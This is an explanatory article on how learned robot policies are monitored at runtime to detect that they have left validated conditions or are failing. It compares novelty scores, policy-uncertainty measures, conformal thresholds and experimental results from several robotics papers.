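# How learned robots detect that they have left the conditions they were validated for

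## What it means for a robot to leave its validated conditions

A learned robot's movements come from a neural network trained on examples, whereas older industrial machines follow instructions written by an engineer. Its makers test it in certain rooms and lighting, with certain objects and tasks. Outside those conditions the network still produces movements, and it may assign high confidence to wrong ones. Runtime monitoring means checking the robot while it works, so that it can stop, slow down, recover or call a person when the earlier tests no longer apply.

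Domain exit is the moment at which the surroundings, the objects, the task or the robot itself no longer match the validated conditions. For example, a maker might test a home robot with one arm and a camera on a mast in bright kitchens, with a set of mugs, plates and pans, on requests to clear the table and load the dishwasher. The surroundings change when the owner moves the table and hangs a dark curtain, which alters most of the camera's picture. The objects change when a thin-stemmed glass, a shape the maker never tried, stands among the plates and alters a small patch of the picture. The task changes when a child asks the robot to carry a full kettle to the sofa, which alters only the words the robot receives. The robot itself changes when a screw in the camera mount works loose and the camera points a few degrees lower than it did at the factory. This alters the relation between the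 picture and the arm, although the picture still shows an ordinary kitchen.

### How a learned policy produces movements

The learned policy is the network that turns sensor readings into motions. Makers train it in one of two ways. In imitation learning, people steer the robot by remote control while it records its camera images and movements, and the makers then train the network to produce similar movements. In simulation, the policy practises by trial and error in a virtual room, and a numerical reward marks the better attempts. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. A VLA starts as a large network pretrained on images and text, and its makers then train it further on robot recordings. This gives it a limited ability to handle instructions that were not in its training. *SAFE* (2025),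 a paper on detecting VLA failures, reports that such models succeed on 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks and 30–60% at unfamiliar ones.

Most of these policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future motions, at each decision. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, takes a new picture and computes the next chunk. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a surgical research robot with chunks of four actions at about ten per second, or about 0.4 seconds of movement. Errors can build up from one chunk to the next, because a slightly wrong motion leaves the robot in a position that its training data covered less well, and the next chunk starts from there.

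A neural network computes an output for any image of the right size and does not stop when the image is unfamiliar. Training shapes the output only near the training examples. Elsewhere, the network returns whatever the fitted function happens to give, in the same format and at the same speed. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) notes that image classifiers often assign high probabilities to wrong labels on unfamiliar data. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) that output actions as tokens also assign probabilities to those tokens, and *SAFE* tested four ways of using these probabilities to warn of failure. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation of failed from successful attempts, the four methods' average scores ranged from 48 to 56 on one set of tasks and from 54 to 62 on another. If a policy's internals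 contain a better warning signal, a separate component has to extract it.

Agia (2026) notes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that an observer cannot easily tell whether a policy is operating within its training data, or whether that data was dense enough there to support reliable behaviour. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) remain sensitive to the shape and position of objects, to lighting and even to the phrasing of an instruction, so a change too small for the robot's owner to mention may affect its behaviour.

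### Three meanings of "outside"

Engineers of automated vehicles call the list of conditions a vehicle is intended to operate in its operational design domain. The ISO standard *Road Vehicles* (2023) describes this as the specific conditions, static and dynamic, within which an automated driving system is designed to function. The word "designed" fits a learned policy poorly, since nobody designed its response to a particular kitchen. For a learned robot, the usable list is narrower and includes only the conditions under which someone has tested it and found that it works. Writing the list is also separate from checking at run time that the robot is still within it, and the draft standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), excluded requirements for monitoring the listed attributes from its scope.

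"Outside" can mean that the input is unlike the training data, which machine-learning researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD). It can also mean that the conditions are not on the validated list, and people often use it for situations in which the policy fails. A situation can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. The home robot may lift a mug with a pattern that appears nowhere in its training data. Its training recordings may include garages, though its maker never tested it in one. And it may drop a familiar kind of mug in a validated kitchen because the handle was wet.

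Experiments show that a robot can succeed even in conditions it was not trained on. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a two-armed robot to clean up a spill using recordings that contained only white and grey towels, then gave it a green one. It usually failed, but it sometimes succeeded. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) sorted their test runs into four groups, by whether they had altered the conditions and whether the robot succeeded. The hard cases for a detector are successes in altered conditions and failures in familiar ones. A detector that reacts only to novelty will stop the first and may let the second continue.

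Sinha and colleagues note that there is no agreed definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data, and that the machine-learning literature mostly asks how much a model's accuracy drops on individual unfamiliar examples. A robot uses its model inside a feedback loop, along with other sensors, a planner and some choice about what to do next, so they judge the robot by whether the whole system remains competent. In one of their examples, a delivery drone's vision network misses an unfamiliar object. If the object is a rare bird far away, the error has little effect, but if it is a nearby tree, the drone may crash. The same error deserves an alarm in the second case but perhaps not in the first.

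The paper also covers what the robot does after the alarm. A robot must always do something, even if it only stands still, so the fallback needs as much scrutiny as the detector. For example, a drone that lands whenever its vision is doubtful may land on a busy road. The paper suggests that a home manipulator could decline to handle unfamiliar objects, or compare the policy's grasp with one from an older, non-learned method. It is a position paper with no experiments, but its case for judging a warning by its consequences seems sound.

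Suppose a home robot clears a thin-stemmed glass without breaking it, although such glasses are outside its validated conditions. An alarm would be a mistake if judged by the outcome, but correct if judged by the validated conditions, since nobody had any evidence that the robot could do this and one success supplies very little. Xu and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. Many of their robot's successes in altered conditions were slow or jerky, and they suggest that some of these perhaps ought to count as failures. Nearly all published results still judge alarms by the outcome of the run, so they measure how well monitors detect failure. How well the same monitors detect that a robot has left its validated conditions is mostly unmeasured.

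### The parts of a monitor and how researchers grade it

A runtime monitor has three parts. The score is a number, recomputed every time the policy acts, that should rise when something is wrong. The threshold is the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. The response is what the robot does after an alarm, such as stopping, backing up to an earlier position, switching to a simpler controller or asking a person to take over. Most papers concern the score, and many never connect the monitor to a response. Huang and colleagues, for instance, say that their framework does not address recovery.

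Researchers test a monitor on rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task, and label each one afterwards as a success or failure. The detection rate is the share of failed rollouts that the monitor flags. The false alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts that it flags at any point. Overall accuracy doesn't show the balance between these two rates. If 90 of 100 rollouts succeed, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 90% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful rollouts it doesn't flag, is 50%.

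Both rates depend on the threshold. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve (the "area under the ROC curve"). This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful one. A monitor on a working robot still needs one threshold, so a high area does not mean that anyone has found a good setting.

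Normalized detection time measures how quickly a monitor raises an alarm. It is the time of the first alarm divided by the maximum length of the rollout, so 0 is the start and 1 the end. Römer and colleagues average it over only the failures their monitor caught, while *SAFE* also includes missed failures and counts each as 1. If a monitor catches five of ten failures, each a fifth of the way through, its detection time is 0.2 by the first method and 0.6 by the second. Papers also differ on what counts as a detection. Agia credits an alarm anywhere in a failed rollout. Huang and colleagues had annotators mark when each failure began and credited only alarms at or after that moment, which is stricter on a monitor that trips early for an unrelated reason. None of these figures measures whether the alarm left enough time to prevent damage.

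### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

Many monitors now set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses past examples to keep the false alarm rate below a chosen level, α. Huang and colleagues set α to 5%. For each task, they ran the policy until they had 19 successful rollouts and recorded the highest score in each. The rule is to sort the N peak scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores.

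If a new successful rollout and the 19 earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the new one has the highest peak. A false alarm occurs only if the new peak exceeds all 19 old ones, so its probability is at most 5%. Small samples limit the method because, with nine rollouts, the lowest false alarm rate it can guarantee is 10%.

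Using one peak per rollout instead of every camera frame matters because frames within a rollout resemble each other. Sinha and colleagues stress that such correlation breaks the usual assumption of independent samples. Whole rollouts come closer to satisfying that assumption. But if the robot moves to a home unlike the one where it made its calibration runs, new rollouts are no longer exchangeable with those runs, and the bound no longer holds.

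Even when the assumption holds, the 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 rollouts that the researchers might have collected. If rollouts are independent, there is about a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that all 19 peaks lie below the level that a tenth of successful rollouts exceed, in which case the true false alarm rate would be above 10%. With their wrist camera, Huang and colleagues saw no false alarms in 60 successful test rollouts on three tasks and two in 20 on the fourth, which is well within what chance allows.

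The bound limits false alarms on successful runs but not missed failures, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. Römer and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that a guarantee about failures would need examples of failures, which they chose not to assume were available. Huang and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a range of scores calibrated on the same 19 rollouts at the same 5% level. Across 320 failed rollouts, the best score caught 95.6% and the worst 1.6%, with false alarm rates of 2.5% and 1.2% respectively.

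The 5% applies to successful attempts, so more than 5% of alarms can be false. *SAFE* describes an alarm as a declaration of failure "with nominal confidence" 1 − α, which might suggest that 95% of alarms are genuine. Suppose the home robot makes 100 attempts and fails in five. If its monitor catches four of those failures and flags 5% of the 95 successes, it raises four real alarms and nearly five false ones.

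A single threshold ignores how scores change over the course of a task. Scores tend to be low at the start of a rollout and rise during difficult moments such as a grasp. A constant threshold has to sit above the highest normal score, so it misses scores that would be alarming during an easy stretch. A time-varying band instead sets a threshold for each time step. Researchers split the calibration rollouts in two, using one part to compute the average score at each step and the other to find how far above that average successful rollouts stray. The threshold at step t is the average μ<sub>t</sub> plus a width h<sub>t</sub>, chosen so that a new successful rollout stays under the band for its whole duration with probability at least 1 − α. Taking the 95th percentile of scores separately at every step would be simpler, but it doesn't provide this guarantee because each step adds another chance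 of a false alarm.

The guarantee costs detections. Römer and colleagues compared all three thresholds in the same monitor, averaging over five tasks and over tolerated false alarm rates from 1% to 10%:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, conformal | 59% | 13% |
| Time-varying band, conformal | 72% | 16% |
| Separate percentile at each step | 91% | 35% |

With both conformal thresholds, the observed rates exceeded the tolerated ones. The test set included altered conditions, and the calibration rollouts were also used to train part of the score, so the bound did not strictly apply. The band is also not always an improvement. On the surgical robot, it removed the two false alarms but lowered the best score's detection rate from 95.6% to 87.5%. A time-based band also assumes that rollouts proceed at about the same pace, and a robot that hesitates in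 an unfamiliar kitchen breaks that assumption.

### What should the score measure?

Conformal prediction works with any score, even a poor one, so what a monitor can catch depends mostly on the choice of score. Researchers have proposed six kinds of warning sign. Xu and colleagues look for camera input unlike that of successful runs. Römer and colleagues also consider the policy's own uncertainty, which they measure by sampling many action chunks for the same scene and computing how disordered the samples are. *SAFE* trains a small network on recorded successes and failures to recognise a failing attempt from the VLA's internal signals. Huang and colleagues use a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will sense next given its actions, and treat a mismatch between its prediction and the real camera image as the warning sign. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*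 (2026) surveys monitors that halt the robot when it breaks a limit someone has written down. *OGAM* (2026) includes a check before the robot moves, in which a language model rewrites the instruction in a standard form and rejects requests that are unsafe or infeasible in the scene.

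## The view that unfamiliar camera input is the warning sign

One reason to watch for unfamiliar camera input is that a robot can fail in more ways than anyone can list, while its training recordings show almost nothing but successes. So the developer models what success looks like and flags everything else. Xu and colleagues, who work mainly at the Toyota Research Institute, illustrate the variety of failures with a simulated arm that puts a square nut on a peg. A single trained policy dropped the nut early in some runs and late in others, left it tilted on the peg in several ways, and sometimes never picked it up. A detector trained only on drops might miss the tilts. Failures also take time to collect. In an earlier project that they cite, a robot made about 2,000 attempts over roughly two hours to provide examples for a failure classifier. That is manageable for one task, but a home robot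 would have to repeat the process for each new one.

Researchers call this one-class detection because the model learns from a single class of example. It uses unfamiliarity as a proxy for failure, since a policy's movements may be unreliable when its input is far from its training examples.

### From a camera image to a score

A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains about 49,000 numbers, and most of them change when a cloud passes the window. A monitor that compared raw pixels would keep raising false alarms. A monitor therefore first passes the image through an encoder, a network that condenses it into a shorter list of numbers called features. Xu and colleagues use the policy's own encoder, which they trained together with the rest of the policy, and append the robot's state, such as whether the gripper is open. One observation then contains 274 numbers in the nut task and 6,220 in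 a harder task on real arms.

The monitor also needs a reference set of familiar observations. Xu and colleagues use the recordings that trained the policy. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) instead uses image features stored while the trained policy ran under normal conditions. The choice determines whether the score measures departure from the training data or from the conditions of those later runs. If a home robot's training recordings include garages but its maker tested it only in kitchens, a score based on the recordings may stay low in a garage, while a score based on the test runs should rise.

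The remaining step is to measure how far a new list of features, z, lies from the reference set. The most direct way is the distance to the nearest stored example z<sub>i</sub>:

score = min<sub>i</sub> ‖z − z<sub>i</sub>‖

*Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* uses this distance, with features from a separate network trained on unlabelled images. *Adapting by Analogy* (2025) uses cosine similarity, z·z<sub>i</sub> / (‖z‖‖z<sub>i</sub>‖), which compares the directions of two feature lists but not their lengths. When the similarity is too low, the robot asks an expert to describe how the new scene corresponds to familiar ones.

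Storing and searching every example becomes expensive, so some monitors summarise the reference set. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which the features vary most and drops the others. K-means clustering then sorts the shortened lists into K groups and keeps only the centre c<sub>k</sub> of each. With P standing for the PCA step, the score is the distance to the nearest centre:

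score = min<sub>k</sub> ‖Pz − c<sub>k</sub>‖

Xu and colleagues use 64 centres, so the monitor computes only 64 distances at each step. This saves computation, but a change that appears only in the dropped directions does not affect the score.

Plain distance also ignores how much each feature normally varies. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the reference features, which records how widely each feature varies and which features vary together:

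score = (z − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (z − μ)

Suppose two unrelated features both have a mean of 0, but the first typically differs from its mean by about 2 and the second by about 0.5. An observation at (3, 0) is 3 units from the mean and has a score of (3/2)² = 2.25. An observation at (0, 2) is only 2 units from the mean but is far more unusual, with a score of (2/0.5)² = 16.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to VLAs, using the features that the network computes just before it outputs a motion. The VLAs in the paper build each action chunk by refining random noise, so these features depend on the noise as well as the scene. The method removes that variation by reusing one noise sample for every observation. It computes a separate mean and covariance for each position in the chunk and takes the largest score, so one unusual step is enough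 to raise an alarm. Preparing the detector takes a single pass over the training data.

Random network distillation (RND) dispenses with distances. The developer creates a network f<sub>T</sub> with random weights and never changes it, then trains a second network f to reproduce its outputs on successful data. The score is the squared difference between the two:

score = ‖f<sub>T</sub>(z) − f(z)‖²

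The random network's outputs are arbitrary, but the second network has learned to match them only near the training examples, so the gap between the two tends to widen elsewhere. Xu and colleagues feed both networks the planned action chunk along with the observation. They note that such methods can be sensitive to how the networks are designed.

A flow model learns a smooth transformation that carries familiar observations, step by step, into standard Gaussian noise. Running the transformation on a new observation O gives a point Z in the noise space. In principle, one can compute the probability density of O itself, but this requires tracking how much the transformation stretches or squeezes space along the way, which is hard to estimate with hundreds of dimensions. Xu and colleagues propose a score called logpZO that skips this calculation and uses only the position of the end point:

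Z = O + ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> f(x<sub>s</sub>, s) ds, and score = ‖Z‖²

Here x<sub>s</sub> is the position of the observation part-way through, and f is the learned velocity. The density of Z is proportional to exp(−½‖Z‖²), so a large score means an improbable end point. If the flow model fitted perfectly, familiar observations in the nut task would score about 274 on average, one for each number in Z, and would usually fall within about 23 of that. A score of 400 would be extremely rare. But training shapes the flow only around familiar data, so it doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar observation will land far from the centre, and this has to be tested by experiment.

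### Depth images

A depth camera measures the distance to the surface at each pixel, and a monitor could encode and score that image like a colour one. In principle, depth would complement colour well, because a patterned tablecloth changes the colour image but hardly changes the shape of the table, and a loose camera mount shifts every measured distance. However, nobody appears to have published a test of a feature-space score on a depth stream, and the behaviour of real depth cameras suggests that the score would need care.

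Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, measured a wrist-mounted stereo camera over 706 remote-controlled episodes. Its readings were precise, with an estimated error of about 0.2 mm at the working distance in their simulation, but about 16% of pixels there returned no reading. The share of these holes varied between 3% and 22% with distance. It also depends on the surface, because stereo cameras match visual texture between two views and can fail on reflective or transparent objects. A novelty score based on depth would therefore change as the arm approached an object, and would probably jump at a polished worktop or a thin-stemmed glass. Some of that novelty would be false, because the shapes in front of the robot would be familiar and only the pattern of holes would be new.

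Whether an alarm would be a mistake depends on how the policy uses depth. Rasool and colleagues trained policies in simulation with eight random seeds and 200 test episodes each. Depth without holes, but with the camera's normal noise, raised success at picking up a cube by about ten percentage points with each of three image encoders, and most of that gain survived noise at twenty times the camera's level. Adding holes at the measured rate eliminated the gain. Policies trained with holes had largely stopped using depth. Replacing the depth image with a blank one lowered their success by only 3 to 18 points, compared with 35 to 52 points for policies trained without holes. For a policy that ignores depth, an alarm about new holes concerns an input with little effect on its movements. An alarm would be right for policies trained on clean depth, because holes that appeared only at deployment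 lowered their success, sometimes below that of policies with no depth input at all.

Rasool and colleagues also found that filling each hole from neighbouring pixels and marking the result as valid restored most of the benefit of depth. A monitor that scored the filled image would probably raise fewer false alarms, but they tested only policies.

### The FAIL-Detect experiments

The broadest comparison of these scores is FAIL-Detect, which Xu and colleagues presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in June 2025. They tested nine scores, all built without any recorded failures:

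| Score | Input | What should make it rise |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Observation | The flow model carries the observation far from the centre of the noise |
| lopO | Observation | The flow model gives the observation itself a low density |
| PCA-kmeans | Observation | The observation is far from all 64 cluster centres |
| CFM | Observation | The flow model's path from observation to noise is curved; on familiar data it is nearly straight |
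| NatPN | Observation | A classifier of observations has little evidence for its answer |
| RND | Observation and action | The trained network fails to match the random one |
| DER | Observation and action | A model that predicts the action has little evidence for its prediction |
| SPARC | Action | The planned motion is jerky |
| STAC | Action | Successive batches of sampled action chunks disagree |

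The last two do not use the camera, so they are a comparison for this view. All but STAC used the time-varying conformal band, with a tolerated false alarm rate of 5%.

The four simulated tasks were placing the nut, moving a can between bins, assembling a frame for hanging tools, and passing a hammer from one arm to another. To create unfamiliar input, the researchers raised the outside camera by 10 cm partway through the run, as if someone had bumped it. This reduced the main policy's success rate from 90% to 63% on the nut, 98% to 84% on the can, 77% to 53% on the frame, and 85% to 63% on the hammer. They ran 1,000 rollouts of each task without the bump and 2,000 with it.

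In the hardware tests, a two-armed robot had to fold a red towel twice and push it to the corner of a table, or stand up a fallen cup and wipe away the spill. In one towel test, a person pulled the towel out of place after the first fold. In another, the towel started crumpled beside a blue spatula that was not in the training data. The spill task used an unfamiliar green towel. Running real robots takes people's time, so each of these settings had at most 50 test rollouts.

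The scores that involve a trained network generally beat the others. Of the 16 comparisons in simulation (four tasks, with and without the bump, on two measures of accuracy), logpZO came first in nine or ten, STAC in four, RND in two and PCA-kmeans in none. The paper gives both counts for logpZO. On hardware, logpZO came first in seven of 12 comparisons. PCA-kmeans came first in only one, but it reached the top three about as often as RND did, even though it stores only 64 points. Alarms often coincided with visible events, such as the nut slipping or both arms dropping the hammer.

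Averaged over settings, the best score's balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. These figures overstate the method's performance because Xu and colleagues identified the best score in each setting after seeing the results there. Suppose eight scores (the number tested on hardware) were equally good, each with a true balanced accuracy of 65%. With 25 failures and 25 successes to test on, chance would move each measured figure by about 7 points in either direction, and the highest of eight independent figures would average about 75%. The real scores were tested on the same rollouts, so their errors were partly correlated and the inflation was probably smaller. Still, someone installing a monitor must choose a score beforehand. If they chose logpZO everywhere, its average on the hardware tests could not exceed 74% and was probably lower. Some hardware settings also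 had far fewer than 25 failures. The test with the pulled towel had only five, so catching one more would raise the balanced accuracy by 10 points.

The threshold was harder to get right. Xu and colleagues calibrated it on successful runs from either the original setting alone or the setting under test. In simulation, the threshold from the original setting still worked after the camera was bumped. On the real robot, it did badly when the towel was crumpled or green. Most performance measures got worse, and at times the monitor flagged nearly every successful run. The researchers attribute this to the slow or jerky successes mentioned earlier scoring higher than successes in the original setting. They also found that their physical robots were more sensitive to the changes they made than the simulated robots were to the camera bump.

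This explanation is plausible, and the alarms were correct in the sense that the robot had left its validated conditions. They were nearly useless for predicting failure, because a monitor that flags every run cannot separate good runs from bad. Calibrating in the new setting helped, but it requires successful runs there, and a robot that has just entered an unfamiliar kitchen has none. Such runs were scarce even in the laboratory. For the crumpled towel, the researchers had only 13 successes to set the width of the band, and under the conformal rule 13 examples cannot guarantee a false alarm rate below about 7%. That guarantee also fails when conditions change, for reasons a later section explains.

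It is also unclear how much the camera contributed. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple information about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the much longer list of visual features. This might help explain why the simulated camera bump did so little harm to the thresholds. Such a score could detect a dropped nut well but barely respond to a new room.

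The advantage of logpZO is clearer in computing time. On one workstation graphics processor, it took 0.04 seconds per step on the nut task and 0.033 on the hammer task. STAC took 1.45 seconds on both, 36 to 44 times as long, because it samples 256 action chunks at every step. The researchers left STAC out of the hardware tests for this reason. In simulation, STAC's alarms usually came after a successful attempt would have ended, although much of that delay came from its constant threshold. With a time-varying band, its average detection time on the nut task fell from 352 steps to 119.

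### When novelty is harmless

The main objection to this view is that a robot may cope with unfamiliar input, as the spill robot sometimes did with its green towel. Anything the camera sees can raise the score, even if it has no bearing on the task. In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) criticize image-based detectors for frequent false alarms when the background, lighting or clutter changes. *Using Visual Anomaly Detection for Task Execution Monitoring* (2021) describes a similar problem in monitoring a robot that placed books on a shelf. The researchers set fixed limits on the errors from the robot's own motion sensors, but expected the remaining error term to shift at run time even when nothing was wrong.

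Defenders reply that a score in the policy's own feature space responds mainly to what the policy uses. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), on humanoid robots for shops, makes this argument most fully. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from the robot's current state to the nearest of several clusters of training states, inside the encoder that the policy uses. It argues that training makes this encoder emphasise differences that matter for control and compress those that do not, so the policy is likely to mishandle a distant state. The argument is easier to make here than it would be for images, because the encoder takes the robot's joint and body readings, which contain no curtains or shadows.

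A novelty score computed from the encoder's features ignores harmless changes in the camera image only if the training data taught the encoder to ignore them. An encoder learns to discard the background if the background varied during training while the right movement stayed the same. If every recording came from one kitchen, a new curtain may shift the features a good deal. The encoder can also discard differences that matter. If every mug in the training data called for the same grip, the encoder might give a thin-stemmed glass almost the same features as a mug. The policy would then grip the glass like a mug, and the score would stay low because it is based on the same features the policy uses.

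The experiments support the reply only in part. Xu and colleagues used the policy's own encoder, yet on the real robot their original thresholds at times rejected nearly every successful run in changed conditions. Seligmann and colleagues use features closer to the final motion, where irrelevant detail has had more chance to drop out. They tested their score on six real tasks with about 80 rollouts each and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a monitor catches every failure without a false alarm. With one VLA, the score reached 1.00 on a kitchen task, 0.90 on a drawer task and 0.78 on a task with cups. With a larger VLA, it reached 0.69 on the drawer and 0.58 on the cups. This measure depends on the share of runs that fail, so the results for the two models are not strictly comparable, but the spread is wide for a single method. Seligmann and colleagues state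 that unfamiliar input need not mean failure, and they pair the score with a check on whether successive action chunks agree. Römer and colleagues likewise combine RND on the policy's image features with a measure of the policy's uncertainty, and they try the combination on harmless novelty in a test that the next section describes.

The opposite error is to miss a failure because everything looks familiar. A robot may put the right book in the wrong compartment without producing a single unusual image. In *RC-NF*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated three kinds of fault: a gripper that stayed open, an object that slipped, and a movement towards the wrong compartment. FAIL-Detect's flow-based score had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.66 for the wrong compartment. Their own monitor also uses a flow model, but its inputs are the outlines of the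 relevant objects, the robot's state and the task instead of general image features. It averaged 0.93, and 0.97 for the wrong compartment. On a real arm, it raised alarms within 0.1 seconds. When they removed the task from the model's input, its score on the wrong compartment fell to 0.81, since movement towards any compartment resembles some successful run.

Rolland and colleagues go further and represent the scene only by the tracked positions of the gripper and the objects that matter for the task. Their simpler score measures how far each object strays from its path in successful demonstrations and whether the objects move together in the usual way. It achieved an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.81 on both of their datasets. The best competing method reached 0.44 on one and 0.35 on the other, and logpZO was among the methods compared. One of the datasets was their own, and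 they left out tasks with liquids or deformable objects, which their method cannot represent. It therefore would not work on the towels in the FAIL-Detect experiments.

A monitor that tracks only the relevant objects, such as a plate and a mug, raises fewer false alarms because it ignores changes like a new curtain. But it will also miss a toddler's hand if nobody listed hands among the objects to track. This may be a good trade for predicting failure on a known task, but it is a poor one for detecting that the robot has left its validated conditions, because the change that matters is often something nobody listed.

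A developer can instead keep novelty and failure as separate outputs. *VLA-Scope* (2026) trains classifiers to recognise unfamiliar input at the start of a task and to name which of seven predefined kinds of change has occurred, and it uses a separate model to estimate the risk of failure. The drawback is that someone must again list the changes in advance. The researchers with the book-shelving robot reported novelty even when the task might succeed, for a practical reason. A covered camera or a push does not always make the task fail, but a pushed robot may need to work out its position again before it places the next book.

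## The view that the policy's own uncertainty is the warning sign

A new curtain changes the camera image, but it matters to the task only if it changes what the robot is about to do. Some researchers therefore monitor the policy's output. The monitor raises no alarm if the home robot plans the same reach for the same mug as it did before the curtain went up, but it does if the robot's plans vary widely or change from one moment to the next, even when the kitchen looks ordinary.

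### Disagreement among several policies

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) applied an early form of the idea to training, where a learner practises a task while an expert stands ready to take over. It trained ten small networks, together called an ensemble, on the same examples and treated disagreement among them as uncertainty. Such networks tend to agree where the training data constrains their outputs and to disagree elsewhere.

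If K policies propose actions a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>K</sub>, their average and variance are

ā = (1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> a<sub>k</sub>, and σ² = (1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> (a<sub>k</sub> − ā)²

The learner acts only if the variance σ² is below one threshold and ā is within another threshold of the expert's action. Otherwise the expert acts. *CubeDAgger* (2025) uses the same two tests as its baseline, with the standard deviation σ in place of σ². A robot in someone's home has no expert's action to compare with, so it can use only the variance test. Menda and colleagues found this the better of the two tests when each was used alone. On a simulated pendulum, the variance test let the learner act near its training examples, while the comparison test also let it act wherever learner and expert agreed by chance.

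The experiments were all in simulation, and treating the policy's uncertainty as a sign of danger rests on the assumption that experts avoid states close to failure, so an unfamiliar state is probably closer to failure than a familiar one. This is reasonable for a pendulum about to tip over, but a rearranged kitchen is unfamiliar without being much closer to an accident.

An ensemble requires training and running K networks. One of the VLAs that Seligmann and colleagues tested has 3.6 billion parameters, so an ensemble of ten would keep 36 billion parameters in memory and run all ten networks for every decision.

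Ensembles also fail when all the members are wrong together. For a correct action a*, the members' average squared error splits into two parts:

(1/K) Σ<sub>k</sub> (a<sub>k</sub> − a*)² = σ² + (ā − a*)²

The monitor measures σ² but cannot measure the other term, the error that the members share. Suppose all ten networks learned to grip from recordings of mugs and now close the gripper to about 8 cm around a stem 1 cm thick. Their chosen widths differ by a millimetre, but all are about 7 cm too large. Members trained on the same recordings tend to have the same gaps, so this is likely to happen with the kinds of object missing from the recordings.

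### Two good ways to grasp a mug

Menda and colleagues assumed that the expert has essentially one way of acting, but people who steer robots by remote control act in varied ways, and recent policies preserve that variety. Like the VLAs in the previous section, diffusion and flow-matching policies start each action chunk from random noise, so one image can yield many different chunks. A monitor can then draw a batch of chunks from a single policy, with no ensemble, and measure how they vary.

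Variance is a poor measure of a policy's uncertainty. Suppose the robot can grasp a mug from the left or the right, and the monitor draws 30 samples of where the gripper will go. A competent policy places 15 samples 5 cm to the left of the mug's centre and 15 samples 5 cm to the right, for a standard deviation of 5 cm. A confused policy spreads its 30 samples evenly over the 10 cm in between, and many of them would drive the gripper into the side of the mug. Its standard deviation is about 2.9 cm, so a monitor that used variance would rate the confused policy as more certain.

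*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated robot that had to push a T-shaped block, which it could approach from several sides. Successful and failed runs both showed high variance, so variance distinguished them poorly.

Researchers have proposed two replacements, one that checks whether the policy keeps to its plan and one that measures how disordered its plans are at a single moment.

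### Keeping to the plan

Agia and colleagues built a monitor named Sentinel around the first question. If each chunk has h actions and the robot carries out the first k before planning again, the last h − k actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first h − k of the new one, so the two should agree. Comparing one old chunk with one new chunk would not work, because the policy may happen to sample a left grasp and then a right one. Sentinel draws a batch of chunks each time and measures a statistical distance D between the two batches. This is the STAC score in the FAIL-Detect comparison. At the j-th replanning it equals the sum of all distances so far:

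η = Σ<sub>i=0</sub><sup>j−1</sup> D(π<sub>i</sub>, π′<sub>i+1</sub>)

Here π<sub>i</sub> is the overlapping part of the plans made at step i, and π′<sub>i+1</sub> is the same stretch in the plans made one step later. Summing the distances lets the monitor detect a robot that is slightly jittery throughout a run, but the sum also grows with the length of the run.

In the best test of this temporal consistency score against novelty, two simulated mobile robots had to close a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with boxes like those in its training and in 41% with boxes of other sizes and proportions. On the changed boxes, the score caught 99% of failures and flagged 7% of successes. Agia and colleagues also tested three detectors that compared image features with those of successful runs, one of which used the policy's own encoder. These flagged 2% to 5% of successes on familiar boxes,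 but on changed boxes they flagged every run, successful or not. A feature-based detector did do well with the T-shaped block, because strange situations and failures happened to coincide in that task.

### Confident, steady failures

A robot can also fail while its successive plans agree with one another. It may stall, drift off, or put an object down in the wrong place. Agia and colleagues call these task progression failures, as opposed to erratic ones. When they changed conditions in ways that mostly produced task progression failures, a check for temporal consistency caught only 44% of them.

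For these failures Sentinel uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The model receives a description of the task, a series of camera frames from the run so far, the time elapsed and the time allowed. It reasons in writing about the robot's progress, then outputs "ok" or "failure". The frames have to span the run, because GPT-4o flagged every run of the box task when the researchers gave it a single image. When they gave it a video, it flagged 9% of successes. Running both monitors together raised the detection rate on steady failures to 93%, but it also raised the false alarm rate by seven percentage points.

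GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. The researchers consider this acceptable because steady failures unfold slowly and need no urgent response. That is true of a stalled robot but less convincing for one steadily carrying a full kettle to the wrong place, which may be dangerous.

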